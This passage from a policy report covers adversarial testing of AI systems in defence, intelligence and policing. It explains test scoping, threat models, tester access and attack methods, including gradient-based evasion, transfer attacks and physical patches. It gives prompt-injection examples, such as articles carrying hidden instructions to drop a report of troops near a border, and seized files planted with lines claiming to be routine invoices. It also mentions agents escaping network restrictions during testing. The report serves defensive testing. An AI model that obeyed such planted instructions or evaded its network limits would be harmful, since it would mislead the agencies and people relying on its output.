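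The last condition is use for a purpose the model was not built for. Suppose a company sells a model that counts cars in satellite images of supermarket car parks, and a defence agency wants to count army trucks with it. The supplier's tests may have been honest and thorough, but shoppers don't hide their cars, so nobody had considered an opponent who hides vehicles. The agency should therefore ignore the old evasion results and test again. Powell and Oswald recommend that the agency flag any repurposing on the card. If it reuses a system in a new context, it should at least update the evidence, and may have to start a new card.

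### Changes that reopen the question

A test result describes one version of a system in one setting, so it may not hold after either changes. Retraining is the most obvious change, since it can undo an earlier fix or bring in poisoned data. The Department of Defense recommends defining the conditions for retraining before a system goes into operation, and that is also a good time to decide which tests should follow. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations that support it, calls for a new assessment after any major change and treats retraining as a common kind of modification. A full test each time isn't feasible for a model that retrains every night. Testers could instead attack the retraining process by inserting bad data and seeing whether the checks catch it.

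The supplier of a hosted model can change its weights, filters or hidden instructions while the product keeps the same name. A contract clause against this, like the one the White House memorandum mentions, doesn't help much if nobody notices a breach. One inexpensive precaution is to send the model a fixed set of attack inputs every week and investigate any change in the answers.

Agencies may also swap models themselves. According to the tailoring guide, adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorisation (the formal permission to operate) unless the system's risk has changed. But an adversarial test may be the only way to find out whether it has, so a new model should lead to a test even if no new authorisation is required.

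New data types can open new routes of attack. A summariser that starts to accept images may also start to follow instructions hidden in them. The guide recommends checking, at every reauthorisation if not sooner, whether a system should add data types or move to a different impact rating. Powell and Oswald also suggest a review when the period for which an agency may keep its data is about to end. They don't connect this to any attack, but membership inference seems the relevant one, because a model can reveal who was in an agency's case files even after the agency has deleted them on time.

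An incident should lead to a test of the attack that caused it, both to confirm the cause and to check the repair. The test is only possible if someone has kept a copy of the system as it was at the time of the incident, and Powell and Oswald recommend contract terms that preserve one. The NSA and other bodies advised organisations in October on how to prepare for AI incidents (NSA, 2026). An attack on another agency that uses the same model should also lead to a test, since the same attack may well work on both agencies' systems.

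Reauthorisation is a backstop that catches changes too gradual for anyone to report, such as staff coming to trust a tool they used to double-check. It also catches changes outside the system, such as opponents learning new attacks while the agency's software stays the same. Kapusta and colleagues want reassessment at regular intervals for similar reasons, and whenever someone identifies a risk that the original assessment didn't anticipate.

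### A decision procedure

The procedure below combines these conditions with parts of the British and American guidance. No agency has published or tried it in this form.

1. Describe the system as the agency will really use it. Record who can influence its inputs, who can query it, what data went into it, where the weights came from, what it can do without a person's approval, and how staff would manage without it. Treat "we don't know" as a bad answer and assume the worst.
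2. For each type of attack, ask whether a realistic opponent has any way to attempt it. If not, skip the attack and write down the fact that rules it out.
3. For each attack that remains, ask what harm it could do and whether staff would notice in time to prevent that harm. If the harm would be serious and staff couldn't count on noticing it, run a full test before adoption. If success would cost the agency next to nothing, skip the attack. Otherwise run a short test.
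4. Look for a test that someone else has already run. It can replace the agency's own only if it covered the same attack on the same version of the model, in a comparable system and against a comparable opponent.
5. List the changes that would reopen each answer, and make the supplier give notice of the ones it controls.

A short test here means a day or two of trying known attacks. A full test gives testers as much access as the agency can arrange and enough time to adapt their attacks to the system.

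The most valuable product may be the list of skipped attacks, with the reason for each. For example, testers might skip extraction attacks because no outsider can query the model. A security team can check that reason, and it stops being true once an ally gets a login. The Department of Defense already lets authorising officials accept the risk of not monitoring a system if they document and justify the decision. Testers who skip an attack should do the same.

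The estimate of harm in step 3 is the weak point, because the people who know the system best are usually the ones who want it approved. Powell and Oswald's card separates supplying the evidence from judging it. An agency could do the same by having someone outside the project check the answers.

### Three systems

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a language model to summarise public news for its own staff. A well-known company supplies the model, which has no tools and no access to other files, and every summary links to the original article. Prompt injection is possible because anyone who can get an article published can put text in front of the model. An attacker could, for example, hide an instruction to leave out a report of troops near a border. But staff can open the article, and other outlets would probably carry the story, so a short test with doctored articles should be enough.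 It would no longer be enough if someone began pasting the summaries into a commander's morning briefing without the links.

A vehicle detector needs much more testing. Suppose a contractor has trained a model on classified drone footage to find military vehicles, a subcontractor's staff labelled the footage, and operators use the results to decide where to look and sometimes what to strike. The opponent owns the vehicles and can paint, cover or modify them. The opponent might also shoot down a drone and recover the model from the wreckage, so testers should have the model's weights when they try to evade detection. A query-based extraction test would be rather pointless, because an opponent with the wreckage doesn't need to query the model. The money would be better spent on making the hardware hard to read.

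Deciding whether to skip membership inference is harder because the footage is classified. An attacker would need a candidate image to check against the training data, and the opponent is unlikely to have copies of the agency's own drone footage. Skipping the test seems reasonable as long as the detector stays with units cleared to see the footage. It would be much less reasonable if the agency wanted to give the detector to an ally.

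The last example is a police counter-terrorism unit that downloads an open-weight language model, one whose weights are public, and uses it without further training. The model runs on an isolated network, where it marks documents from seized laptops as relevant or irrelevant and can look up names in a case database. Suspects wrote many of the documents. They can't query the unit's copy, but they can download the same model and practise on it. They don't know which model the police use and never see the results, so part of the attack is guesswork. But a suspect can easily add a line to every file saying that it is a routine invoice. Missing a relevant document could leave a plot undetected or deprive an innocent defendant of evidence.

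| Attack | News summariser | Vehicle detector | Seized-document sorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Short test, together with prompt injection | Full test with altered vehicles and the weights in hand | Full test with reworded and badly scanned documents |
| Prompt injection | Short test with doctored articles | Skip: it takes no written instructions | Full test, with the database lookup connected |
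| Poisoning and backdoors | Supplier's test, if it covers this version; otherwise a short test | Full test: contractor and subcontractor both handled the data | Full test for backdoors, plus a conventional scan of the file |
| Attacks on availability | Skip: staff can read the news themselves | Short test with large numbers of decoys | Short test with files built to stall it, since a big seizure is too much to read by hand |
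| Model extraction | Skip: the supplier sells access to anyone | Skip: no outsider can query it | Skip: the weights are already public |
| Membership inference | Skip: no agency data in the training set | Skip until the agency wants to share it | Skip until the unit trains it on case files |

Five of these 18 combinations warrant a full test, and eight warrant none. The proportions depend on the assumptions about each system, but they suggest that an agency can take adversarial testing seriously without running every attack on every model.

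### Speed and the burden of testing

Some officials would consider even five full tests too many. The Department of War's strategy, which Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that such barriers are "now treated as operational risks". The tailoring guide isn't a statute, so the board could presumably waive tests that only the guide requires.

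There is a serious argument that an agency should accept the supplier's evidence, deploy the model, and watch it closely. A unit that waits three months for a better detector fights with a worse one in the meantime, and people may die as a result. Suppliers know their models better than any customer does, and one good test by a supplier can serve hundreds of buyers. Real use also produces feedback that no laboratory can match, and the strategy calls for that feedback within days and updates "faster than the enemy can adapt".

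Monitoring works poorly against attacks that show no sign of having succeeded. If someone hides a column of tanks from a detector, the operator sees an empty road and has nothing to report. A backdoor produces no symptoms until its owner uses it, and nobody can take back a leaked secret. Evidence from the supplier is also incomplete, because the supplier hasn't seen the system that the agency will build around the model. In the Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, Powell and Oswald warn that suppliers tend to pitch their products instead of setting out the limitations. A government summary of the study lists reluctance to share information as a limit of the whole approach.

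The strategy's best-known sentence, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", also compares the wrong risks for deciding when to test. Alignment roughly means that a model behaves as its makers and users intend. Whether or not the sentence is right, a weakness that an enemy can use on demand is a different risk, and a fast rollout spreads it to more units. Frequent updates may break some attacks, but an attack developed against one model often works on its successor.

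At the other extreme, an agency could test every model before adoption. There are good reasons for this. People are bad at predicting which tools will become important, opponents look for whatever the agency has neglected, and a universal rule prevents a keen project manager from avoiding a test by arguing that a system is harmless. Using the same few tests for every model also lets the agency compare products and work harder on making those tests sound. Powell and Oswald accept these advantages of a standard set of tests, but worry that testing could become a tick-box exercise that doesn't suit the particular system. They recommend a small, approved collection of methods with guidance on choosing between them.

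The strongest objection to universal testing is that there aren't enough testers. Powell and Oswald's interviewees reported that expertise was scarce inside government and that review boards might not have the capacity to look at every system. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* attributes demand for outside assurance partly to the same shortage, but finds that a lack of funding and slow procurement hold it back. An agency that must test 200 systems with a team of six will probably just run a quick script on each. That would be too weak a test for a vehicle detector and an unnecessary one for a canteen menu planner. The paperwork is also hardest for start-ups, which have fewer people to do it.

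The usual compromise is to sort systems into low, medium and high risk tiers and reserve the hard tests for the top tier. This focuses effort where the harm would be, and it fits Powell and Oswald's finding that tolerance should vary with the use, the potential harm and the urgency. But a single tier gives little guidance on which attack to try, and it can leave out what an opponent would gain, as the 2024 list of high-impact uses did. The news summariser would be placed in the bottom tier and not tested, although a stranger can write to it directly. Someone may later connect it to the agency's files without having its tier reviewed.

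The procedure above is a form of tiering, but it grades each attack on a system instead of the system as a whole. This takes more thought at the start but should reduce testing later. It still depends on honest answers, so a universal rule would be safer in an agency where project managers routinely play down risks.

Reusing results can reduce the burden further. The Belfer Center's *Agile AI Partnerships*, which draws on 152 interviews, proposes a grid that maps AI uses by risk level, similarity and testing status, so that agencies can see which results they can reuse. The proposal includes using results from low-risk applications to speed up the evaluation of higher-risk ones. This may work well for ordinary reliability, but it is risky for adversarial testing because the opponent in the high-risk case is likely to be more skilled and to try much harder. It is safer to apply results from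 a tough test to an easier setting.

Kapusta and colleagues attribute much of the delay to separate offices for safety, cybersecurity and ethics, which may each make developers repeat tests or rewrite the same report. They expect most of the time savings to come from clear and consistent requirements. Their view is plausible, and they want faster adoption, but neither they nor the Department of War give figures for how much time adversarial tests take. Without them, it's hard to tell whether dropping the tests would save months or days.

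An agency that wants new models within 30 days can do much of the work before they come out. It can build a copy of the system for testing, write and automate the attacks that apply to it, and agree in advance who will judge the results. When a new model arrives, the testers put it into the copy, rerun the old attacks overnight, and spend the remaining weeks looking for new ones.

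## How a test is scoped

Scoping a test means deciding, before testing begins, what the test is for, what the testers may touch and what result would count as a failure. An agency in a hurry may skip this and just give a contractor a login and ask for a report in two weeks. The report will then cover whatever the contractor found easy to try. Public rules give little help with scoping, so the steps below combine ordinary security-testing practice with ideas from British and American guidance.

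### The decision and the boundary

A test plan should begin with the decision it has to inform and the name of the authorising official, the person who accepts the remaining risk and permits a system's use. The decision should be specific, such as whether detectives may leave unread the documents that the sorter marks irrelevant, rather than a general question such as whether the model is secure. Testers of the sorter would then know that a missed document matters far more than a false alarm. The agency doesn't need to pay for a test if no finding would change the official's decision.

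The next step is to decide which parts of the system the testers will attack. A language model in use usually has a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), a retrieval step that fetches documents, input and output filters, tools, and people who read the results. The official needs a test of the model and all of these parts together. Testing the model alone is also useful because it shows how much protection remains if a filter fails.

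Testing a system's parts separately doesn't show how secure the whole system is. Suppose 30% of planted instructions work on a model, and the supplier of a filter reports that it stops 80% of them. If the two defences fail independently, 6% of the instructions would get past both. But an attacker will look for wording that beats both, so the actual rate could be higher.

The scope of a test should include people if the agency relies on them to catch errors. Testers can slip doctored documents into an exercise and see whether the analysts notice.

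### The threat model

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. It should be specific enough to settle whether a particular attack is fair. "A sophisticated state actor" is too vague because it rules nothing out. A more useful description is "a smuggler who can email documents to the agency, never sees its answers and can spend a month practising on public models", which rules out stolen weights but allows practice on a substitute. Most systems need more than one threat model, since a stranger who writes the inputs and a subcontractor who labels the training data can reach different things.

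It's hard to decide how much the attacker should know. Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, because secrets leak and the owner may never find out. But few language models are likely to withstand an attacker who knows everything and has unlimited tries, so a test on those terms could fail every candidate and not help an agency choose between them. The agency can instead run the attack twice, with one team that knows everything and another that knows only what the threat model allows. If the second team does much worse, the system's safety depends partly on a secret, and the agency can ask how long that secret will last.

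### Choosing the attacks

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, publishes a free catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). It follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional hacking. Each column is a tactic, which is something an attacker needs to accomplish, and lists techniques for accomplishing it. The columns are in roughly the order of a real attack, from reconnaissance to final damage. Most of the tactics come from conventional hacking, but two are specific to AI: getting access to the model, and preparing the attack, for example by training a substitute model. Two terms in the Pentagon's tailoring guide, "chaff data" and "cost harvesting", are also the names of ATLAS techniques.

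NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks mainly by what they break, while ATLAS also covers the steps that lead up to them. In one ATLAS case study, fraudsters bought photographs, turned them into moving images, and fed these into phones modified to let them control the camera input. This fooled a Chinese tax office's face recognition system. A tester who only altered photographs could have missed the modified phones.

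The team can go through the techniques and mark each one "test", "skip" or "covered elsewhere", for instance by a penetration test. ATLAS doesn't rank techniques by how likely they are to be used against a particular agency. It contains only what someone has already reported or demonstrated, so testers who just work through the list won't try new attacks that an opponent might invent. It seems sensible to keep perhaps a quarter of the time for the testers' own ideas.

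### What access buys

The most detailed recent work on access for outside testers is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, and Google supported the project. It covers only closed frontier models (the most capable general models, whose developers keep the weights private) and excludes testing by regulators and police, so an agency would need to adapt its advice somewhat before using it.

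The three levels of access are black-box, grey-box and white-box. Grey-box here means that testers can see only part of the model's internals, which is less access than a "gray-box" attacker has in NIST's taxonomy.

| What the testers get | What it lets them do | Level in Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An interface only | Try what an outsider could try | Black-box |
| The probabilities behind each answer | See that a failed attack came close, and improve it | Grey-box |
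| The system prompt | Aim attacks at the system's actual instructions | Grey-box |
| Permission to train the model further | See how easily someone could strip out its safeguards | Grey-box |
| The weights | Calculate gradients, watch the model's internal activity, make unlimited tries on their own machines | White-box |
| The full training data | Look for poisoned records; check guesses about who is in the data | White-box |
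| The system's logs | Find out which layer stopped an attack, and whether anyone noticed | Not listed |

Much of the difference between the levels of access comes from gradients. A gradient shows which way to change each number in an input to push the model towards a wrong answer, and how strong the effect would be. Testers with the weights can compute the whole gradient in one calculation, which takes little longer than an ordinary run. Testers without them can estimate it by changing one number at a time and watching the model's scores. A small colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so each step of the attack would take about 150,000 queries, and an attack may need dozens of steps. More efficient black-box methods need far fewer queries, but they are still slower than using the weights.

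Breaking a system in a black-box test is as good evidence as breaking it in a white-box test, but a black-box pass is weaker evidence than a white-box pass, because the model may be robust or the testers may have run out of queries. Hurel and colleagues add that black-box testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and that their habits bias which ones they choose. They also cite an argument by Stephen Casper and others that black-box analysis can misidentify why a model gave an answer, which could lead an agency to fix the wrong thing. A white-box pass isn't proof of robustness either, since the testers may have used their access badly.

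Testers should have the model's weights even if real attackers aren't expected to get them. One reason is that attackers have more time. An opponent can work on a system for years, while the testers may have three weeks, and the extra access partly makes up for the difference. Attackers may also get the weights through a leak. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

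### Queries, time and skill

The plan should set a query budget and compare it with the number of queries a real attacker could send. If a police chatbot allows each account 100 questions an hour, someone with 50 accounts could ask 3.6 million questions in a 30-day month. If the testers get only 5,000, they are simulating a much weaker attacker, and the agency should either raise the budget or give them more access.

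A plan can't easily specify skill, but it should name the testers and their relevant experience, because a pass from someone who has never broken a model is weak evidence that the system is secure. The plan can also include a check on the testers, in which the agency gives them a second copy of the system with a known weakness and doesn't tell them which copy is which. If they miss the weakness, their clean report on the real system is weak evidence too. The check takes extra days, and the planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural one, but the check does catch a team that isn't really trying.

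### Limits set in advance

The testers and the official need to agree on the measures and the worst acceptable result before anyone sees the results. Suppose the testers hide 12% of vehicles from a detector. A project manager who has promised the system by spring will call that a good score, and a sceptic will call it a disaster. Neither can easily prove the other wrong unless the plan already sets a limit.

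There are few published limits that an official could adopt. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, recommends that the British defence ministry's AI centre publish minimum thresholds for each of the ministry's five levels of AI risk. Until someone publishes such thresholds, the official has to set limits based on how many failures the mission could withstand. The limits should also cover ordinary performance, because a sorter that marks every document relevant would defeat any attempt to hide one but would be useless for sorting.

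### Rules for the test itself

Testers should normally attack a copy of the system. Sometimes they have to use the live one, for example to find out whether the security team notices an attack. A live test needs agreed hours, a person with the authority to stop it, and a way to find and delete everything the testers put in. A fake confession that testers wrote to fool a document sorter could do damage if it stayed in a case file.

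When a system acts through tools, testers should also disconnect anything an agent must not touch, because the model may do something that neither they nor the agency intended. The October guidance on AI incidents from the NSA and other bodies contains ten practices for handling agents that get round network restrictions, move sensitive data or break into other systems during testing. Testers should expect such incidents more than most people do, because they are deliberately trying to make the system misbehave.

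Using classified data slows testing because the testers need clearances and the computers have to be in a room approved for classified work. The findings may also be more sensitive than the model, because an opponent could use a working attack. Invented or declassified data lets the agency choose from many more testers, but the results will be less realistic. One compromise is to have outsiders develop attacks using invented data and then have cleared staff run the best ones on the classified data.

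The plan should also specify who is told about a flaw, how quickly, and who may delay telling them. Telling the supplier may get the flaw fixed for every customer, but it can also reveal what the agency uses the model for. The agency can often avoid this by reporting the flaw with a made-up example. Deciding whom to tell is harder when the supplier can't fix the flaw and other agencies use the same model, because each additional person who knows makes a leak more likely. Allied agencies probably still need to know, since an opponent may find the flaw even without a leak.

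The plan should also list the attacks that were skipped. If the testers left out an attack because the supplier withheld the weights or the money ran out, rather than because no opponent could attempt it, the official needs to know that the omission leaves a gap in the evidence.

### Suppliers who refuse access

Suppliers have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. Hurel and colleagues identify seven kinds of security risk, from theft of the model to old accounts that nobody closes. They rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, and query access and evaluation results as the least risky. These ratings are only indicative, but they can help testers decide what to ask for when a supplier refuses full access. Read-only access to the weights, on the supplier's own machines and with no way to copy them, would give testers most of what they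 need for an evasion test.

Developers vary widely in how much access they allow evaluators. Those that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but nobody has settled what "sufficient" means. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's technology department (DSIT), lists access to information among the main challenges for the country's assurance market.

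An agency has the most influence before it signs the contract. JSP 936, the British defence ministry's rule on AI, provides for access to weights, training data and evaluation code, but CSIS points out that this depends on the supplier's cooperation. The ministry's standard contract terms grew up around patents, designs and technical documents and don't cover weights or training data. CSIS proposes new clauses, which are not yet standard:

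- specified rights over the training data, the weights, the evaluation data, the operational data and the configuration files;
- a copy of the weights, training data and configuration files with a neutral third party, so that the ministry can recover them if the supplier fails or refuses access;
- disclosure of the models and components inside the product, and of the countries where it runs, when the contract is signed and whenever these change materially;
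- a minimum period of notice before the supplier withdraws the service or materially changes it.

In return, the agency can offer many of the protections that Hurel and colleagues recommend, such as accounts that expire automatically, security checks on the testers, and a duty to report breaches and destroy data afterwards.

Some of their other protections would interfere with an agency's test. They suggest logging and reviewing the testers' sessions, which could show a supplier which attacks an intelligence service worries about. They also suggest a strict ban on collecting a model's answers the way someone copying it would, which is what a model extraction test involves. The agency needs exceptions for both, or at least a rule that the session logs stay with the agency.

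If the supplier still refuses, the agency can buy a different model, restrict the model to uses where a failure would do little harm, or ask a mutually trusted third party to run the attacks. It can also accept black-box evidence, as long as the official knows the evidence is black-box. The worst choice is to accept the supplier's own summary in place of a test. Several officials interviewed for the Alan Turing Institute's *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (2026) saw suppliers' claims about the safety of their own products as marking their own homework.

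### Who does the testing

The agency's own staff know the mission and already have clearances, but they may work alongside the people who want the system approved. British intelligence agencies do most of their assurance in-house and use outside tools for a few specialised tasks, according to the Turing Institute's market study. Defence relies more on outsiders. Police forces have outsourced some routine testing, and for live facial recognition they went to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company. The facial recognition tests covered accuracy and bias, so they don't show that the same arrangement would suit an adversarial test.

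Three American bodies that could help changed their names in 2026. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) traces the renaming to a September executive order that told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and finds that some still use the old term. A contract that refers to one of these bodies should probably give both the old and new names.

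NIST has a centre for AI testing, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its work since 2025 has included looking for backdoors in rival countries' AI, so it is a natural place to ask about a foreign open-weight model. But it is very small, and an agency can't count on it to test a document sorter. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

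The NSA's AI Security Center is now the Super Intelligence Security Center. It has the clearances and the knowledge of real opponents that NIST's centre may lack. Its place in the organisation is less certain. The NSA lists it under the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, whose future was unclear in September, when Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that one of the new centres would cover AI.

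The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Department of War Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) describes the office's job as giving troops AI tools "at speed and scale". Congress has also told the head of the office to lead the team that will write the department's framework for assessing AI models. These two duties conflict, and outsiders may find it difficult to see which one takes priority. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reported that experts want the office to publish more, as it did under its old name.

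In Britain, the AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. It concentrates on the most advanced models, and much of its work examines what malicious people could do with them. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in November 2024, brings together intelligence agencies, universities and companies to study threats to AI. It is more useful for finding new attacks than for hiring testers. In the defence ministry's AI Model Arena, which opened in November 2025, suppliers compete to show how their models perform on military tasks under both ordinary and adversarial conditions. CSIS wants the Arena made permanent. The Arena is less useful for testing the system that an agency builds around a model, because AI inside a larger platform is hard to test in a competition of this kind.

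That leaves contractors such as Advai, which has had British defence innovation money since 2020 to study how AI systems fail. The UK government's *When AI assurance saves lives* quotes its motto, "We don't make AI - we break it." Buyers have trouble telling good contractors from bad ones because there is no certification scheme. The need for security clearance also limits the choice, and police interviewees in the market study described going back to the same handful of vetted companies.

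The study, based on 15 interviews between August and October 2025, found that government bodies lacked people who could run tests and people who could judge what a contractor was offering. Contractors struggled to find staff who understood the models, the law and the military or police work. More than 12,000 people work in British AI assurance, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), but the industry has no agreed list of the skills they need. Adversarial testers are presumably a small fraction of these workers.

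Published prices are even scarcer. A £1.5 billion British contract with QinetiQ covers the testing of military equipment in general, so it is almost no help in estimating the cost of attacking one model. Durations are also hard to find. The defence ministry's new fast-track process for buying software and AI is supposed to take three months, which sets a rough upper limit for a test that has to finish before the purchase. An agency will mostly have to estimate the person-days itself.

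### A one-page plan

A test plan can be short even for a system that needs full tests, as with the police unit's open-weight model for sorting seized documents. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether detectives may leave unread what the sorter marks irrelevant. The head of the unit decides. |
| System under test | This version of the weights, the unit's prompt, the text-extraction software and the name lookup, on an isolated copy with an invented case database |
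| Attacker A | A suspect who writes the files, can practise on public models for months, doesn't know which model the police use and never sees a result |
| Attacker B | Someone who altered the weights before the unit downloaded them |
| Access | Informed team: the whole system and its logs. Blind team: only what attacker A has. |
| Documents | 200 relevant and 200 irrelevant, all invented by detectives. The teams practise on 100 of the relevant ones; the other 100 are for scoring. |
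| Unaltered documents | 400 runs. Limit: the sorter misses at most 4 of the 200 relevant documents and sets aside at least 120 of the 200 irrelevant ones. |
| Evasion: rewording and bad scans | Informed team: 25 tries on each scoring document (2,500 runs). Blind team: one try on each (100 runs). Limit: 10 hidden documents for the informed team, 3 for the blind team. |
| Prompt injection: planted lines | Informed team: 5,000 practice runs, then its ten best lines on every scoring document (1,000 runs). Blind team: ten lines on every scoring document (1,000 runs). Limit: no line hides more than 3 documents or makes the sorter look up a name. |
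| Backdoors | A scan of the file, a comparison with the publisher's fingerprint and ten person-days of searching. Limit: no mismatch and no backdoor found. |
| Availability | 50 files built to stall the sorter. Limit: none blocks the queue for more than two minutes. |
| Time and people | Three testers for 15 working days, or 45 person-days |
| Rules | No real case files and no live database. The head of the unit hears of any serious flaw the same day and decides who else to tell. |
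| Left out | Model extraction: the weights are public. Membership inference: the unit hasn't trained the model on case files. Dishonest officers: the force's own vetting covers them. Photos and audio: the sorter doesn't take them. |
| If a limit fails | The sorter may put documents in order of priority, but detectives still read them all. |
| Run again when | The weights, prompt, extraction software or lookup changes, or the unit trains the model on case files |

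The test includes 10,000 runs on the unit's copy, not counting the backdoor search and the 50 stalling files. At four seconds each, these runs would take about 11 hours of computing, so nearly all the cost is staff time. When scoring an attack, the testers leave out any document that the sorter misses even without the attack.

The blind team gets only one try at each document because a suspect can't revise a file after the police have seized the laptop. The limit for planted lines is stricter than the informed team's limit for rewording because a short script can paste the same line into 10,000 files, while a suspect has to reword documents one by one.

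The backdoor entry is the weakest part of the plan. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the file since the publisher released it. But the publisher could have planted a backdoor before then, and testers might not find it in ten days of searching.

A single missed document could be the one that describes the plot, so some detectives will reasonably object to any limit above zero. But tired people with 50,000 files to read miss documents too. The unit could mix the same doctored documents into a normal day's reading for a few detectives and count how many they miss. If they miss more than the sorter does, a limit of zero would keep the unit using the less reliable method.

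## Testing for evasion and prompt injection

The plan for the police unit's document sorter gives one team 25 tries at each document. What the team learns from those tries depends on how it searches for a change that makes the model sort the document wrongly. Researchers developed most of these search methods on images, where every pixel is a number that an attacker can raise or lower slightly. Words can't change by such small amounts, so tests of language models need other methods.

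### How an attacker searches

An evasion attack on an image is usually a search for the change that increases the model's error most without exceeding a set limit. The attacker measures the error with a loss function, $J$, which is low when the model confidently gives the right answer and high when it confidently gives a wrong one. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, the attacker wants the change $\delta$ that solves

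$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\epsilon$ is the most any one pixel value may change. A small $\epsilon$ keeps the image looking the same to a person. Testers can also limit the total change, or allow any change inside a small patch.

Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues proposed a quick approximate solution, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The attacker moves every pixel value by the full amount allowed, in whichever direction the gradient shows would increase the error:

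$$\delta = \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

An evasion attack can take just one gradient calculation. One such attack made a network that reads handwritten digits misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

A simple linear model shows how small changes can add up. Suppose a crude vehicle detector multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a vehicle if the total is above zero. The inputs range from 0 to 1, and the average weight, ignoring plus and minus signs, is 0.02. The attacker moves every input by 0.05, down if its weight is positive and up if its weight is negative, so that every move lowers the score. The total shift is

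$$1{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 = 1.0$$

A vehicle that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2, and the detector misses it, though no input has changed by more than a twentieth of its range. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight were either 0.02 or −0.02, they would typically shift the score by only about 0.03. So a supplier who finds that the detector still works after adding random noise to some images hasn't tested it for evasion.

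*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation. The gradient at the original image can therefore be a poor guide to how the network behaves after a large step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

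$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ reduces any pixel change that exceeds the limit to the limit. With a limit of 0.05, a tester might take 40 steps of 0.005 and then start again from several random points near the original image. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports running it from 100,000 random starting points around each image examined, to check that the search wasn't missing much worse errors. An agency doesn't need that many, but its test report should give the limit, the number of steps and the number of restarts, because a weak model can look strong if the tester takes only five steps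 from one starting point.

### Searching without the weights

An attacker who can only query the model has two main ways to find an input it will misclassify, according to NIST's taxonomy. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can use them to estimate the gradient. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search the boundary where the label changes for the point closest to the original image. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so even a limit of 100 queries an hour would delay an attacker by only about ten hours.

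Attackers who can't query a model can develop an attack on a substitute, then try the same attack on the real one. This often works because different models learn similar boundaries between categories. Researchers used insights from a substitute to evade Proofpoint's commercial email protection system. Some changes to images are "universal", meaning that the same pattern fools a model on most images and also works on other models. An opponent who has never seen the agency's vehicle detector could still practise on public ones. Testers imitating this opponent should use several substitutes, since an attack may fail to transfer only because they chose a poor one.

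A black-box attack is also a useful check on a white-box test, because some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without making the model harder to fool. If the black-box attack succeeds more often than the white-box attack under the same limit, something is wrong with the white-box attack, and the agency shouldn't rely on its result.

### Stickers, patches and wigs

Opponents can rarely edit an agency's drone footage, but they can change what the camera sees, for example by putting a pattern on the roof of a truck. The pattern has to fool the model from different distances and angles and in different light, so attackers search for one that works on average across many simulated views. This method is called expectation over transformation.

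The best-known example is a stop sign that a model read as a 45 mph speed limit sign. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's research agency, cited it when it launched a programme on such attacks. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues tested this attack in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018) by putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The model misread the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car.

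That figure probably overstates the danger to a drone's vehicle detector. The researchers had the model's weights, and the model only had to label a sign. A detector has to find the object first, and NIST's taxonomy describes detectors as harder to fool because the attacker must beat many overlapping guesses about where the object is. A field test should also count failures by the passes on which the operator gets no alert, rather than by frames. If the detector spots a truck in 15% of the frames as a drone passes over, the operator will probably still get an alert.

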